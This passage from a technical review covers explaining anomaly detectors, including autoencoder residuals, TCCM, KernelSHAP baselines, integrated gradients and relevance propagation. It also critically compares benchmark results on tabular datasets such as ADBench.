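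Engineers who monitor industrial processes knew about this problem before autoencoders became popular, and call it fault smearing. Van den Kerkhof, Vanlaer and colleagues analysed three common ways to divide an alarm among the measured variables and found smearing in all of them. Smearing can highlight variables that the fault did not affect and obscure those that it did.

One remedy is to keep suspect values from influencing the code. *Estimation of Dimensions Contributing to Detected Anomalies with Variational Autoencoders* (2018) does this for variational autoencoders, which represent each record by a probability distribution over codes, by leaving out a set of features when estimating that distribution. In the thermometer example, leaving out the first reading would give a reproduction of (0, 0, 0), and the broken thermometer would account for all of the error. The method becomes unreliable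 if it leaves out far more features than are faulty, or if most features are faulty. Another remedy is to compute Shapley values for the errors, as Takeishi does for PCA and *Explaining Anomalies Detected by Autoencoders Using SHAP* (2019) does for autoencoders.

### Anomalies that an autoencoder reproduces well

Sometimes an obvious anomaly produces no alert. If all three thermometers read 1,000 degrees above normal, the record (1000, 1000, 1000) lies on the line, and its reconstruction error is zero. Normal records have small errors because real thermometers never agree perfectly, so the impossible record ranks as less anomalous than any of them. COPOD and ECOD would flag it because all three values are extreme.

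Bouman and Heskes prove that PCA, and linear autoencoders in general, can reconstruct points far from all the training data with zero error. These models project data onto a line or plane, which leaves any point already on it unchanged. Because the line or plane extends forever, it contains points arbitrarily far from the training data.

Most autoencoders are nonlinear, but many behave linearly far from the data. Their units often use the ReLU function, which leaves positive inputs unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Beyond the edge of the data, the units may all stop switching on or off, so the network acts linearly there. Sigmoid units, whose output levels off for very high and very low inputs, make this less likely.

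Bouman and Heskes first tested small networks on artificial data with two features and 100 points per cluster. With ReLU units and a single cluster, the error was almost zero in a region well outside the data, lower than in much of the region the normal points occupied. With two clusters, the error was low in part of the empty space between them. Sigmoid units avoided the first problem but not the second, although the error between the clusters never fell below that of every normal point.

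They then trained an autoencoder on images of the handwritten digits 4, 5 and 7, using a code of two numbers, which is short enough to search completely. They decoded points from all over the code space into images, ran each image through the autoencoder again, and looked for small reconstruction errors. One image shared some features with the training digits but resembled none of them. Its error was 0.014, while the lowest error for any training digit was 8.47. (Pixel values ran from 0 to 1, so an average error could not exceed 1, and these figures are probably sums over all pixels.) When the normal digits were 0 and 1, a blend of the two had an error of 0.022, while the lowest error for real digits was 1.61.

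The search doesn't show how often real anomalies go undetected, because Bouman and Heskes made the images with the autoencoder's own decoder, which favours images that the network can reproduce. One of the low-error regions they found was harmless because it contained slanted 1s, which are unusual but normal. Whether a harmful region appeared depended on the choice of digits and the random starting weights. Some regions disappeared after one pass through the training data and came back after the next.

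This inconsistency is a problem for users because a team without labelled anomalies can't tell whether its autoencoder has such a region, and good results on past anomalies don't rule one out. Bouman and Heskes advise users to search for badly scored anomalies before relying on an autoencoder. For longer codes, where a full search is impossible, they suggest an optimisation method that moves step by step towards records with low error.

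### Why training does not prevent it

Yamaç, Mustu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Unsupervised Learning Succeed or Fail?*, trace these failures to the training loss, which rewards reproducing normal records well but doesn't limit what else the network can reproduce. Suppose a company's normal transactions are either purchases, where only the amount varies, or service charges, where only the fee varies, so that they lie on the two axes of a plot of amount against fee. A linear autoencoder that reproduces both kinds perfectly must also reproduce every combination of amount and fee, including a large purchase with a large fee, which never occurs. Yamaç and colleagues call this join blindness. A nonlinear network can avoid it, but minimizing the ordinary loss doesn't require it to.

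The opposite failure occurs when the code is too short. The network may then keep only what the normal groups have in common and reproduce their distinctive features badly, which causes false alarms. Shortening the code to catch more anomalies can therefore also produce more false alarms.

Join blindness can also affect real anomalies. Yamaç and colleagues use 4, 5 and 7 as the normal digits, as Bouman and Heskes do, and explain that an autoencoder can reproduce a handwritten 1 with little error because the 1 lies close to the range spanned by those three digits.

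As a remedy, they alter normal records during training. The loss rewards the network for producing something close to the original record, and penalises it for staying too close to the altered one. If s is the original record, s̃ the altered one, ŝ the network's output for s̃ and d a measure of distance, the added loss is

d(ŝ, s) + max(0, α · d(s̃, s) − d(ŝ, s̃))

where α sets how far the output must move away from the altered record. The network needs no labelled anomalies, but the guarantee covers only the kinds of alteration it has seen.

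The kind of alteration used in training would also affect the explanations. If training altered one thermometer's reading at a time, the network could learn to reconstruct (3, 0, 0) as (0, 0, 0), which puts all the error on the broken thermometer. Random noise on all three readings would instead lead the network to output something close to (1, 1, 1), and the error would be spread across all three thermometers as before.

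*Wasserstein normalized autoencoder for anomaly detection* (2025) changes the objective in another way. It trains the autoencoder to reproduce the training data and also to learn its distribution, because the error should be higher where training records are rarer.

### TCCM

In *Scalable, Explainable and Provably Robust Anomaly Detection with One-Step Flow Matching*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2025) present Time-Conditioned Contraction Matching (TCCM), a detector for tabular data whose explanations they call intrinsic. TCCM is inspired by flow matching, a technique for generating data that trains a network to predict the velocity that carries points from one distribution to another. TCCM's network predicts a vector from each record to a single point, the origin.

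1. TCCM rescales the features so that the average normal record lies at the origin.
2. For each normal record z, it draws a random time t between 0 and 1 and gives the network both z and t.
3. It trains the network f to output −z, the arrow from the record to the origin.

The loss and the score are

Loss = average of ‖f(z, t) + z‖

Score = ‖f(z, 1) + z‖

where ‖·‖ is the length of a vector, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. If the network has learned the arrow for a record correctly, the sum f + z is close to zero. For an anomaly, the arrow should miss the origin, and the score is the distance by which it misses.

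The vector f + z has one entry per feature. Li and colleagues use the absolute values of these entries as the explanation and contrast this with post-hoc methods such as SHAP, which estimates Shapley values. The absolute values rank the features correctly by their contribution to the score, but they do not sum to it. If the entries are 2, −1 and −1, the absolute values sum to 4, while the score is √6, or about 2.45. The squared entries sum to the square of the score.

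Among 45 detectors trained only on inliers, TCCM had the best average rank across 47 datasets, but its lead over a standard autoencoder was not statistically significant. It also scores records quickly, because each needs only a single pass through a small network.

### Whether TCCM's explanation differs in kind

Reversing the sign of the network's output turns TCCM into a network that reproduces its input. If r = −f, the score becomes ‖z − r‖, the length of an ordinary residual. Reversing the signs of the last layer's weights would make this change without altering any score or explanation. The time t makes little difference, since the target is −z at all times, and Li and colleagues found that accuracy hardly depended on the t used for scoring.

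Li and colleagues reject the comparison, arguing that TCCM learns a vector field rather than a reconstruction of its input and has no bottleneck that could discard signs of an anomaly. They also tested it against an autoencoder that receives the same time input. TCCM did as well or better on eight datasets, with clear leads on Wilt and on a dataset of gamma-ray measurements. But the autoencoder had a bottleneck and had to reproduce the time input as well as the record. Either difference could explain the result, so the test is not evidence that predicting −z works better than predicting z.

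TCCM differs from an autoencoder in having no bottleneck, but this makes its score harder to understand. A bottleneck at least gives a reason to expect an autoencoder to reconstruct unusual records poorly. TCCM's network has two hidden layers of 256 ReLU units, enough to copy at least 128 features exactly with the sign reversed. If it learned to do this, it would give every record a score of zero, including anomalies. Li and colleagues consider this highly unlikely and saw no sign of it in training. Detection still depends on the network learning a rule for normal records that does not carry over to other records, and the residuals do not show an investigator why the rule failed for a particular payment.

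Their theory also predicts that errors will spread. To show that anomalies get higher scores, they assume that the network's output for an anomaly is the negative of the anomaly's projection onto the normal data, plus noise. Under that assumption, the output for (3, 0, 0) is about (−1, −1, −1), and the entries of f + z are about 2, −1 and −1. These are the linear autoencoder's residuals, and the working thermometers account for half of their total absolute value.

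Li and colleagues prove that TCCM's score is stable. If the network amplifies any change in its input by at most a factor of L, then changing a record changes its score by at most L + 1 times the size of that change. The same proof covers the vector f + z, so the explanation is equally stable. But the bound is useful only if L is small, and it also applies to an ordinary autoencoder.

The claims about the explanations are based on two experiments. In the first, handwritten 1s are normal and 7s are anomalous, and the explanation highlights the horizontal stroke that distinguishes a 7 from a 1. This result is plausible, but the evidence is only a few example images, and the detector's ROC-AUC on the task was only 0.76.

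The second experiment used artificial records with 5 to 25 features, one to three of them faulty. TCCM's largest entries matched the faulty features exactly for at least 99.6% of the anomalies. However, the normal features were independent of each other, so a faulty value gave the network no basis for predicting different values elsewhere. The faults were also large, at 15 to 20 standard deviations. Even without a network, picking the most extreme values in each record would have identified them almost every time.

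## Explaining a deep detector afterwards with Shapley values and gradients

An autoencoder's residuals show which features it reproduced badly, but not which inputs caused the errors. Post-hoc methods look for the cause by changing the inputs and recording how the score changes, or by tracing the score back through the network. Tritscher, Krause and Hotho (2023), in *Feature relevance XAI in anomaly detection*, sort these methods by what they require from the detector. Some need only its scores, some also need its gradients, and some work only for one type of detector.

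COIN uses only the detector's decision about which records to flag. It fits linear boundaries between a flagged record and groups of nearby normal records, then treats the features with the largest weights as the reason for the flag. The explanation can be plausible, but it would be the same for any detector that flagged the record, so it isn't evidence of what a particular detector computed.

### Shapley values and KernelSHAP

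Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a group's winnings among its players. Here the players are the n features, and v(S) is the detector's score when the features in the set S have their actual values and the others have baseline values. The share of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! · (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over all sets S that leave out feature i, and |S| is the number of features in S. The second bracket is the effect of switching on feature i after the features in S. The first is the fraction of all orders in which exactly those features come before it. The shares add up to the difference between the record's score and the baseline's.

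Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced SHAP, a family of methods for estimating Shapley values. They proved that these values are the only additive split of a model's output that meets three conditions. The shares must add up to the output, a missing feature must get nothing, and a feature's share must not fall if the model changes so that the feature matters at least as much as before. The proof does not determine what should replace a missing feature.

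With 8 features there are 256 sets to evaluate, and with 54 there are about 18 quadrillion. KernelSHAP, the version of SHAP that works for any detector, therefore uses a sample:

1. Choose some background records, usually from the training data.
2. Pick a set of features to keep. Build hybrid records that have the flagged record's values for those features and a background record's values for the rest, and average the detector's scores for them.
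3. Repeat this for many sets.
4. Fit a linear model that predicts the average score from which features were kept. Its coefficients are the estimated Shapley values.

The fit gives a set S the weight

w(S) = (n − 1) / [ C(n, |S|) · |S| · (n − |S|) ]

where C(n, |S|) is the number of sets of that size. With 8 features, a set of one or seven features counts 20 times as much as a set of four. Lundberg and Lee prove that these weights make the regression return the exact Shapley values if it includes every set. LIME, an older method, fits a similar linear model with weights chosen by rule of thumb, so its shares need not add up to the score.

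### Explaining the largest reconstruction errors

In *Explaining Anomalies Detected by Autoencoders Using SHAP*, Antwarg and colleagues use KernelSHAP to explain why an autoencoder's output differs from its input.

1. They rank the features by reconstruction error and keep the top ones, which together make up a chosen part of the total, such as 80%.
2. For each of these features, KernelSHAP explains the reproduced value in terms of the other inputs.
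3. An input that pushed the reproduced value away from the actual one counts as contributing to the anomaly. An input that pushed it closer counts as offsetting the anomaly.

Their example is a prescription for a large amount of painkillers, where the autoencoder expected a small one. The patient's age of 30, clean medical history and recent earlier prescription all lowered the expected amount, so they contribute to the anomaly. A car accident raised the expected amount, so it offsets the anomaly. An investigator who sees the accident in the table may decide that the prescription is legitimate, which a list of residuals would not have suggested.

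The method can also trace an error that has spread across several readings to its source. In the example of the three thermometers, the first is broken, the record is (3, 0, 0) and the autoencoder reproduces it as (1, 1, 1). With a background of (0, 0, 0), the method shows that the first thermometer's reading raised the second's reproduced value from 0 to 1, so an engineer can see that the error began at the first.

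The explanation for the broken thermometer is less useful. The network predicted a lower reading because the other two thermometers' readings were low, but those readings equal the background values, so KernelSHAP gives them no share. With a background of (3, 3, 3), each would get a share of −1.

Antwarg and colleagues tested the method in 2019 on artificial data with six features, where the fifth was the sum of the first two and the sixth the sum of the third and fourth. They hand-built autoencoders that calculated one feature of a sum from the other two, and created 5,000 anomalies by changing the fifth or sixth feature. An explanation was correct if it named all three features of the broken sum. Seven explanations missed a feature, and using a larger background set corrected all seven. The method also passed a second test, with a trained autoencoder and 22 binary features.

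In these tests, the method finds the features a network uses, which is evidence of faithfulness. The tests don't measure whether it can also pick out the faulty value, because the expected answer contains the same three features no matter which of them was wrong.

A robustness test replaced one feature with random noise, retrained the autoencoder and checked how prominently the noise appeared in explanations. On card payments and network traffic, the noise was significantly less prominent with KernelSHAP than with LIME. Another test replaced the values of features named in the explanations and measured whether the records became less anomalous. The table gives the average score of 400 anomalies after these values were replaced with the feature means.

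| Features set to their mean | Card payments | Network traffic |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0252 | 0.0005 |
| The feature with the largest error | 0.0197 | 0.0011 |
| Features chosen with KernelSHAP | 0.0173 | 0.0006 |
| Features chosen with LIME | 0.0189 | 0.0023 |
| Features chosen at random | 0.0181 | 0.0017 |

For card payments, replacing the features KernelSHAP selected with their means reduced the anomaly score most, but replacing random features reduced it nearly as much. For network traffic, replacing features with their means raised the average score, whichever features were selected. Replacing them with the autoencoder's reconstructions worked better and lowered the score to 0.0003 for the features KernelSHAP selected. A feature's mean is therefore not always a harmless substitute, although many explanation methods use it as one.

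### The baseline decides the answer

The attribution depends on the baseline, as it does with the Mahalanobis shares. For the thermometers, normal records have three equal readings, and the record (3, 0, 0) has a squared error of 6. If the baseline is (0, 0, 0), only the first reading differs from it. Changing that reading from 0 to 3 raises the error from 0 to 6, so the first thermometer is attributed the full error of 6.

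If the baseline is (3, 3, 3), the first reading is already at its baseline value, so its Shapley value is 0. Switching either of the other two readings to 0 raises the error to 6, and switching the other as well leaves the error at 6. Each is switched before the other in half of the orders, so each has a Shapley value of 3.

Both baselines are normal records, and both sets of Shapley values are correct. The first set explains why the record is more anomalous than one from a tank at its usual temperature, and the second explains why it is more anomalous than one from a tank 3 degrees warmer. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) makes the general point that different background data define different Shapley values, so the values from two backgrounds need not be approximations of a single true answer.

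Choosing the average normal record gives the right answer for (3, 0, 0) but the wrong one for (0, 3, 3). If the tank is 3 degrees warmer than usual and the first thermometer is stuck at its usual reading, the record is (0, 3, 3), and all the blame falls on the two working thermometers.

| Baseline | Shares for (3, 0, 0) | Shares for (0, 3, 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Average record, (0, 0, 0) | 6, 0, 0 | 0, 3, 3 |
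| Warm tank, (3, 3, 3) | 0, 3, 3 | 6, 0, 0 |
| Nearest normal record | 4, 1, 1 | 4, 1, 1 |

The first thermometer is faulty in both cases, but neither fixed baseline identifies it both times. Using the nearest normal record as the baseline, (1, 1, 1) in the first case and (2, 2, 2) in the second, works better. However, the resulting shares equal the autoencoder's squared residuals, so the Shapley calculation adds nothing and a third of the blame still falls on working thermometers.

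The ideal baseline is what the record would have been without the fault. This baseline assigns all 6 to the broken thermometer in both cases, but finding it requires knowing which thermometer is broken.

### Why anomaly detection makes the choice hard

Grey pixels are often a reasonable baseline when a network classifies photographs. Tritscher and colleagues show a picture of a dog in which a grey patch hides the whole animal. They also use a patch to hide all the damage in a picture of a wire mesh with bent wires, but a mesh with a grey patch is itself an anomaly, so the anomaly score can stay high and the explanation can miss the bent wires.

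The nearest normal picture is a better source of replacements, but its wires do not line up with those around the patch, so the edges look like new damage. On simulated accounting records in which auditors had marked the signs of fraud, KernelSHAP's average ROC-AUC for finding the marked fields ranged from 0.56 to 0.89 when only the baseline was changed. The nearest normal record gave the lowest figure, possibly because it differs from the fraudulent record in many harmless fields, each of which can receive part of the attribution.

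The problem with the grey patch also occurs in tables. Even if a bank's fees always rise with the amount, a hybrid record may combine an amount of 5,000 euros with the fee for a 20-euro payment. The detector was not trained on such payments and may give this one a very high score. KernelSHAP includes that score in its averages, so the explanation partly describes how the detector treats impossible payments.

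Lundberg and Lee's definition of SHAP values would avoid this problem, because it replaces missing features with values that are likely given the remaining features. KernelSHAP ignores the remaining features when choosing replacements, because it assumes, as ECOD does, that features are independent. But likely replacements are hard to find for anomalies. If the first thermometer reads 3 and the second reads 0, no normal record shows what the third should read. Takeishi and Kawahara (2020), in *On Anomaly Interpretation via Shapley Values*, therefore consider it unrealistic to estimate these replacements for anomalous records.

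*RelShap* (2026) proposes replacement values that respect the relations between columns, such as a rule that one column determines another. It finds these rules in the data and takes the missing values from a lookup table. However, the table may have no suitable entry for an anomaly that breaks one of the rules.

### Letting the detector choose the baseline

Takeishi and Kawahara let the missing features take whatever values make the record look most normal. If e is the anomaly score and x the flagged record, they define

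v(S) = the lowest e(y) among records y near x that match x on the features in S

so the score that remains must come from the features in S. For the thermometers, any single reading can be part of a normal record, so v is zero for every set with one feature. The second and third readings also agree with each other, so v is zero for that pair too. The first reading conflicts with either of the others, and the best value for the remaining one, 1.5, still leaves an error of 4.5.

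If the search can move the readings any distance, the shares are 3.5, 1.25 and 1.25 for both (3, 0, 0) and (0, 3, 3). The broken thermometer gets the largest share in both cases, without anyone choosing a baseline. But its share is 58% of the total, less than the 67% it gets from the residuals.

In practice, the search minimizes the score plus a penalty for moving away from the record:

e(y) + (γ / m) · Σ (yᵢ − xᵢ)² / xᵢ²

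where the sum runs over the m missing features and γ sets the strength of the penalty. Dividing by xᵢ² causes a problem in standardised data, where a feature close to its mean has a value close to zero. Even a small change to that feature then incurs a large penalty. If this keeps the stuck thermometer in (0, 3, 3) at 0, its reading is the same whether it is missing or present, so it gets no blame.

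Running the search for every set of features would take too long, so Takeishi and Kawahara run it once with no feature fixed and once for each feature fixed alone, then average the results to get values for larger sets. They consider this practical for up to 100 to 500 features. They tested the method by altering one feature of a normal record. In 22 of 24 combinations of dataset and detector, it ranked the altered feature higher on average than KernelSHAP did.

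A search for low scores can also exploit the detector's mistakes. When Tritscher and colleagues applied it to the damaged wire mesh, it produced pictures that looked identical to the original, bent wires included, but that the detector scored as normal. The same could happen with an autoencoder that reproduces some anomalies almost perfectly, like those Bouman and Heskes studied. The resulting explanation may be faithful, since it shows which small changes lower the detector's score, but an inspector would learn little from it about the mesh. Tritscher and colleagues suggest restricting the search to realistic records, as is done in the search for counterfactual explanations, which are small changes that would reverse a decision.

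### Leaving features out altogether

A detector based on probability densities needs no replacement values for the features left out, because it can compute the density of any subset of features. *On Using the Shapley Value for Anomaly Localization* (Blum, Fang and Freytag, 2025) studies this case for sensors. It defines the value v(S) of a set S of sensors as the negative logarithm of the density of their readings.

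If the sensors are independent, v(S) is a sum of one term per sensor, so adding a sensor to S always adds that sensor's term. Blum and colleagues prove that in this case a test based on Shapley values makes exactly the same decisions as one based on the individual terms, but requires more computation. For the same reason, Shapley values would add little to an additive detector such as PyOD's ECOD, whose terms are already visible.

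When sensors depend on each other, Shapley values can flag a healthy sensor as faulty. Suppose two standardised readings have a correlation of 0.9, and the healthy one is at its mean while the faulty one is three standard deviations above its own. Ignoring constants, the faulty reading has a Shapley value of 14.1 and the healthy one 9.6, because the healthy reading makes the faulty one less likely. Both values grow with the square of the fault's size, so a large enough fault puts the healthy sensor above any fixed threshold. In simulations by Blum and colleagues, the probability of wrongly flagging a healthy sensor approached one as the fault grew.

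A ranking would still put the faulty sensor first in this example. The single terms, 4.5 and 0, would not wrongly attribute part of the anomaly to the other sensor, but like ECOD's terms, they ignore combinations.

The same two numbers describe the earlier payment with a very large amount and an average fee. The fee gets about 40% here, compared with nothing under the Mahalanobis split. That would help an investigator if someone had tampered with the fee, but mislead them if the amount was wrong.

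### Background samples and running cost

Sampling the background adds random variation to the explanation. With normal thermometer records as the background, the first thermometer's share for (3, 0, 0) is 6 − 2m, where m is the average temperature of the sample. The share is 5 if the sample averages 0.5 and 7 if it averages −0.5. Analysts who rerun KernelSHAP with new samples can therefore get different explanations for the same alert.

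In *Explaining Deep Learning-based Anomaly Detection in Energy Consumption Data*, Noorchenarboo and Grolinger (2025) reduce this variation by choosing background records that resemble the anomaly, especially on the features that matter most to the model. Across five datasets and ten types of model, explanations varied about 38% less on average. This is evidence that the explanations are more stable, not that they are more accurate. With a fixed baseline of (3, 3, 3), explanations would not vary at all, but they would still attribute the anomaly in the record (3, 0, 0) to the working thermometers.

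A larger background sample also reduces the variation but takes longer. Takeishi and Kawahara follow the software's recommendation of 2,048 sets plus two for each feature. With the 200 background records that Antwarg and colleagues used, explaining one payment with 30 features would require 421,600 hybrid records. A small autoencoder can process them quickly, but a bank with thousands of alerts a day would have to allow for the computing time. The exact calculation is infeasible for large systems, as *Statistical Analysis of using the Shapley Value for Sensor Anomaly Localization* (2026) also notes.

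### Gradients

A gradient measures how fast the score changes when a feature changes slightly. One backward pass through a neural network gives the gradients for all features, so this method needs far less computation than KernelSHAP. Gradients do not work for detectors such as Isolation Forest, whose scores change in steps.

In *Towards Explaining Anomalies*, Kauffmann, Müller and Montavon (2018) explain that gradients alone are a poor guide to anomalies because they describe how the anomaly score would change rather than why it is high. The score can peak midway between two groups of normal records, and at that peak the gradient is zero. At the shop where payments are about 5 or 500 euros, a payment of about 250 euros could therefore be highly anomalous and still get no explanation from the gradient.

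Integrated gradients, a method that Sundararajan and colleagues proposed in 2017, add up the gradients on the way from a baseline b to the record x:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − bᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂e/∂xᵢ (b + α(x − b)) dα

Here α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the record, and software approximates the integral with a limited number of steps. Like Shapley values, the shares add up to the difference between the record's score and the baseline's. In the coffee example, the path from 5 to 250 euros crosses the region where the score rises, so the amount gets a share of that difference.

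Integrated gradients do not remove the baseline problem. For the linear thermometer autoencoder, they give the same shares as Shapley values for every normal baseline. Both give 6, 0 and 0 from the average record, and 0, 3 and 3 from the warm tank. Tritscher and colleagues also found adversarial baselines for integrated gradients. Takeishi and Kawahara's search greatly improved the match with the marked damage on the wire meshes, although the baseline pictures still contained the damage.

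How a detector is trained also affects these explanations. In *Toward Faithful Explanations in Acoustic Anomaly Detection*, Elrashid, Deschênes and colleagues (2026) compared an ordinary autoencoder for industrial sounds with a masked one, which learns to fill in hidden parts of its input. They applied six explanation methods, including integrated gradients and maps of the reconstruction error. The masked autoencoder detected slightly fewer anomalies, but its explanations were more faithful and located the anomalies more precisely in time.

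### Passing the score back through the network

Layer-wise relevance propagation divides the anomaly score among the units of the last layer, then divides each unit's share among the units that feed it, and so on back to the input features. The total stays the same at every layer. Deep Taylor decomposition derives the division rules from a simple approximation of what each unit computes.

Kauffmann and colleagues adapt this to the one-class support vector machine, which compares a record with a selection of training records called support vectors. With a common measure of similarity, the score is

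o(x) = −ln Σⱼ αⱼ · exp(−‖x − uⱼ‖² / (2σ²))

where uⱼ is a support vector, αⱼ its weight, and σ sets how quickly similarity fades with distance. They rewrite this formula as a network with two layers. The first computes the distance to each support vector, and the second takes a soft minimum, which depends mostly on the smallest distances. They then explain the score in two steps:

1. Divide the score among the support vectors, with most of it going to the nearest ones.
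2. Divide each support vector's part among the features, in proportion to the squared differences (xᵢ − uⱼᵢ)².

The rewriting reflects a difference between normal and anomalous records. A record is normal if it resembles at least one support vector, so the best explanation shows which ones it resembles. A record is anomalous only if it is far from all the support vectors, and at a great distance they are hard to tell apart, so Kauffmann and colleagues explain anomalies by features.

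The nearest support vectors act as the baseline, so no one has to choose one. If the support vector nearest to (3, 0, 0) is (1, 1, 1), the anomaly is attributed to the three thermometers in the ratio 4 : 1 : 1. If it is (0, 0, 0), the anomaly is attributed entirely to the first. The advantage of support vectors over a baseline chosen by an analyst is that the detector uses them to compute the score.

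Kauffmann and colleagues also trained a detector on neutral online comments and applied it to insulting ones. In a sarcastic comment that began with "Fantastic!", that word received the most relevance. The detector flagged it only because it is rare in neutral comments, but a reader might conclude that the detector had recognised the sarcasm. The method also gave relevance to common words missing from the comment, such as "the" and "to", which a reader would be unlikely to see as reasons.

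Relevance propagation is harder to apply to autoencoders because the input affects the score in two ways: through the network that reproduces it, and directly, when the reproduction is compared with it. Tritscher and colleagues explain that the rules cannot divide relevance between these two routes and still preserve the total. The usual solution is to treat the input as a constant in the comparison. For the linear thermometer autoencoder, this leaves no information, because the gradient through the network alone is zero for every record. On the accounting data, restoring the direct route raised the average ROC-AUC for finding the marked fields from 0.65 to 0.88, but the relevance shares no longer had to add up to the score.

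### From heat maps to concepts

On images, all these methods produce heat maps. Like FCDD's, these do not explain what is wrong. De Santis, Leo and Brambilla (2026) try to describe the anomaly in words in *Augmenting Visual Anomaly Detection with Automated Interpretability*. Their detector, PatchCore, uses a pretrained network to turn each image patch into a list of numbers, and scores the patch by its distance from the nearest patch in a collection of normal images.

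1. For each patch, they compute the difference between its numbers and those of the nearest normal patch.
2. They train a sparse autoencoder on these differences. It learns 64 patterns for each type of product and describes each patch with at most four of them.
3. A multimodal language model looks at patches where a pattern is strong and at similar patches where it is absent. It describes the pattern and labels it as an anomaly, a distractor or uncertain.

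One pattern, in images of packets, was described as an "upside-down (flipped) packet label". Another, in images of cans, was a glossy reflection, which the model labelled as a distractor. On average, the model labelled 41 of the 64 patterns as distractors and 22 as anomalies, which suggests that much of what PatchCore detects is harmless variation.

De Santis and colleagues test these labels by changing the detector. They remove the distractors from each patch, amplify the anomaly patterns and recompute the score. This raised the mean ROC-AUC across 40 product types from 0.872 to 0.886, while choosing the same numbers of patterns at random lowered it to 0.855. Labels derived directly from the scores of a few known normal and anomalous images reached 0.881, so the descriptions were responsible for only part of the gain.

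The descriptions mattered more when lighting, position or background changed. On three other product types photographed under such changes, the language model's labels raised the ROC-AUC from 0.607 to 0.660, whereas the labels derived from scores lowered it to 0.564. In a small sample, a reflection may coincide with defects by chance, but a language model that identifies it as a reflection can still rule it out.

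Removing anomaly patterns lowered the scores of anomalous images more than those of normal ones, which suggests that the labels are faithful on average. But no one knows the true meaning of each pattern, and De Santis and colleagues call the descriptions hypotheses, so an inspector who reads "upside-down label" should still look at the packet. The method also typically needs about ten anomalous images per product to learn the patterns, so it does not suit a factory that has never recorded a defect.

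## What readable detectors cost in accuracy

Explaining a deep detector afterwards is worthwhile only if it finds anomalies that a readable detector would miss. On tables without labels, this depends mostly on whether the training data contains anomalies. If it does, the readable detectors COPOD and ECOD are about as accurate as most deep detectors. If it contains only normal records, they are much less accurate than the best method, which is simple nearest-neighbour search, but so are many deep detectors. The accuracy gap is widest when labelled anomalies are available.

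### The early benchmarks

*ADBench* (Han, Hu and colleagues, 2022) compared 30 detectors on 57 datasets. Forty-seven datasets were existing tables, and ten were image and text collections that pretrained networks had converted into numbers. Fourteen detectors used no labels, including ECOD and Deep SVDD, a neural network that learns to place normal records close to a single point. None of the fourteen was statistically better than the others.

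Han and colleagues also created artificial anomalies of known types. For one type, they fitted a vine copula to the normal records, then generated anomalies in which each feature kept its distribution but was independent of the others. Detectors such as ECOD, which score each feature separately, cannot distinguish these anomalies from normal records. For some types, the best detector trained without labels did better than those trained with labels, so knowing what kind of anomaly to expect can help more than having labelled examples.

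*Unsupervised Anomaly Detection Algorithms on Real-world Data* (Bouman, Bukhsh and Heskes, 2024) compares 33 detectors on 52 tabular datasets. Each detector's results were averaged over a range of sensible settings, because tuning needs labels. Extended Isolation Forest, a variant of Isolation Forest that can also make slanted cuts, was significantly better than most of the others. It did best on datasets whose anomalies lie in sparse regions, while nearest-neighbour search did best where anomalies lie in regions that are sparse only compared with their surroundings. Bouman and colleagues concluded that these two detectors were enough for these datasets, although they also tested autoencoders, Deep SVDD and other neural networks.

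### Two recent studies with different winners

Diop compared WAND, the detector based on witness directions, with 16 others on 47 ADBench tables. Each detector received unlabelled data that included anomalies and scored those same records. The mean rank below is a detector's average position when all 17 are ranked by ROC-AUC on each table.

| Detector | Mean ROC-AUC | Mean rank |
|---|---|---|
| WAND | 0.777 | 5.64 |
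| Isolation Forest | 0.762 | 6.04 |
| COPOD | 0.748 | 7.23 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.729 | 7.54 |
| ECOD | 0.744 | 7.79 |

Mean ranks had to differ by 3.60 to be statistically distinguishable, so these five detectors are tied. None of the 17 detectors is a deep network, so Diop added three deep ones on 16 of the tables, again with contaminated training data. Isolation Forest led with a mean ROC-AUC of 0.854, followed by WAND and a variational autoencoder at 0.821, Deep SVDD at 0.798 and an ordinary autoencoder at 0.790.

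Diop and Plantevit got a different result with DIFFINT, the autoencoder built around intervals. On 48 ADBench tables, it had the best mean rank of 23 detectors, 4.10. LUNAR, a neural network that uses distances to nearest neighbours, came second at 6.00, and an autoencoder came third at 7.42. Mean ranks had to differ by 5.01 to be significant in this comparison, so DIFFINT was not significantly better than LUNAR, the autoencoder, TCCM, a Gaussian mixture model, Isolation Forest or a variational autoencoder. It was significantly better than ECOD and HBOS.

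The paper describes all seven leading detectors as significantly ahead of the other sixteen, but the mean ranks support this only for DIFFINT. The seventh detector has a mean rank of 8.90 and the eighth 9.20, a difference far too small to be significant.

Much of the difference between the studies comes from the training data. Diop and Plantevit trained DIFFINT, the two autoencoders and TCCM only on normal records, and the other 19 detectors on contaminated data. Among the four with clean data, DIFFINT had a mean rank of 1.69, the autoencoder 2.50, TCCM 2.83 and the variational autoencoder 2.98. These ranks suggest that putting intervals inside an autoencoder does not reduce accuracy on average, but because all four detectors are neural networks, they don't show how simple detectors would have done with the same clean data.

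The treatment of failed runs also helped DIFFINT. A detector that didn't finish on a dataset received the worst possible rank there. Without the nine datasets where this happened, DIFFINT's lead over LUNAR shrinks from 1.90 ranks to 0.39, even though LUNAR had worse training data.

### What clean training data changes

*Adapting Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Tabular Anomaly Detection* (Bershtman and Cohen, 2026) tests the same detectors on 47 ADBench datasets with both kinds of training. The table shows mean ROC-AUC. FOCUS is the paper's own method, based on a pretrained network, and DTE is a deep detector that estimates how much noise separates a record from the data.

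| Detector | Contaminated training | Clean training | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| COPOD | 0.744 | 0.745 | 0.001 |
| ECOD | 0.739 | 0.742 | 0.003 |
| HBOS | 0.744 | 0.774 | 0.030 |
| Isolation Forest | 0.764 | 0.796 | 0.032 |
| Deep SVDD | 0.709 | 0.747 | 0.038 |
| DTE | 0.743 | 0.815 | 0.072 |
| TCCM | 0.722 | 0.808 | 0.086 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.739 | 0.851 | 0.112 |
| FOCUS | 0.800 | 0.859 | 0.059 |

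COPOD and ECOD match or beat the three older deep detectors when training data is contaminated, but gain almost nothing from clean data. Nearest-neighbour search gains the most of any detector in the table. *FlexTab* (Polewczyk, Schambach and colleagues, 2026), from a second team, reports the same pattern on ADBench. ECOD's mean ROC-AUC was 0.712 with contaminated training data and 0.706 with clean data, while that of nearest-neighbour search rose from 0.697 to 0.814.

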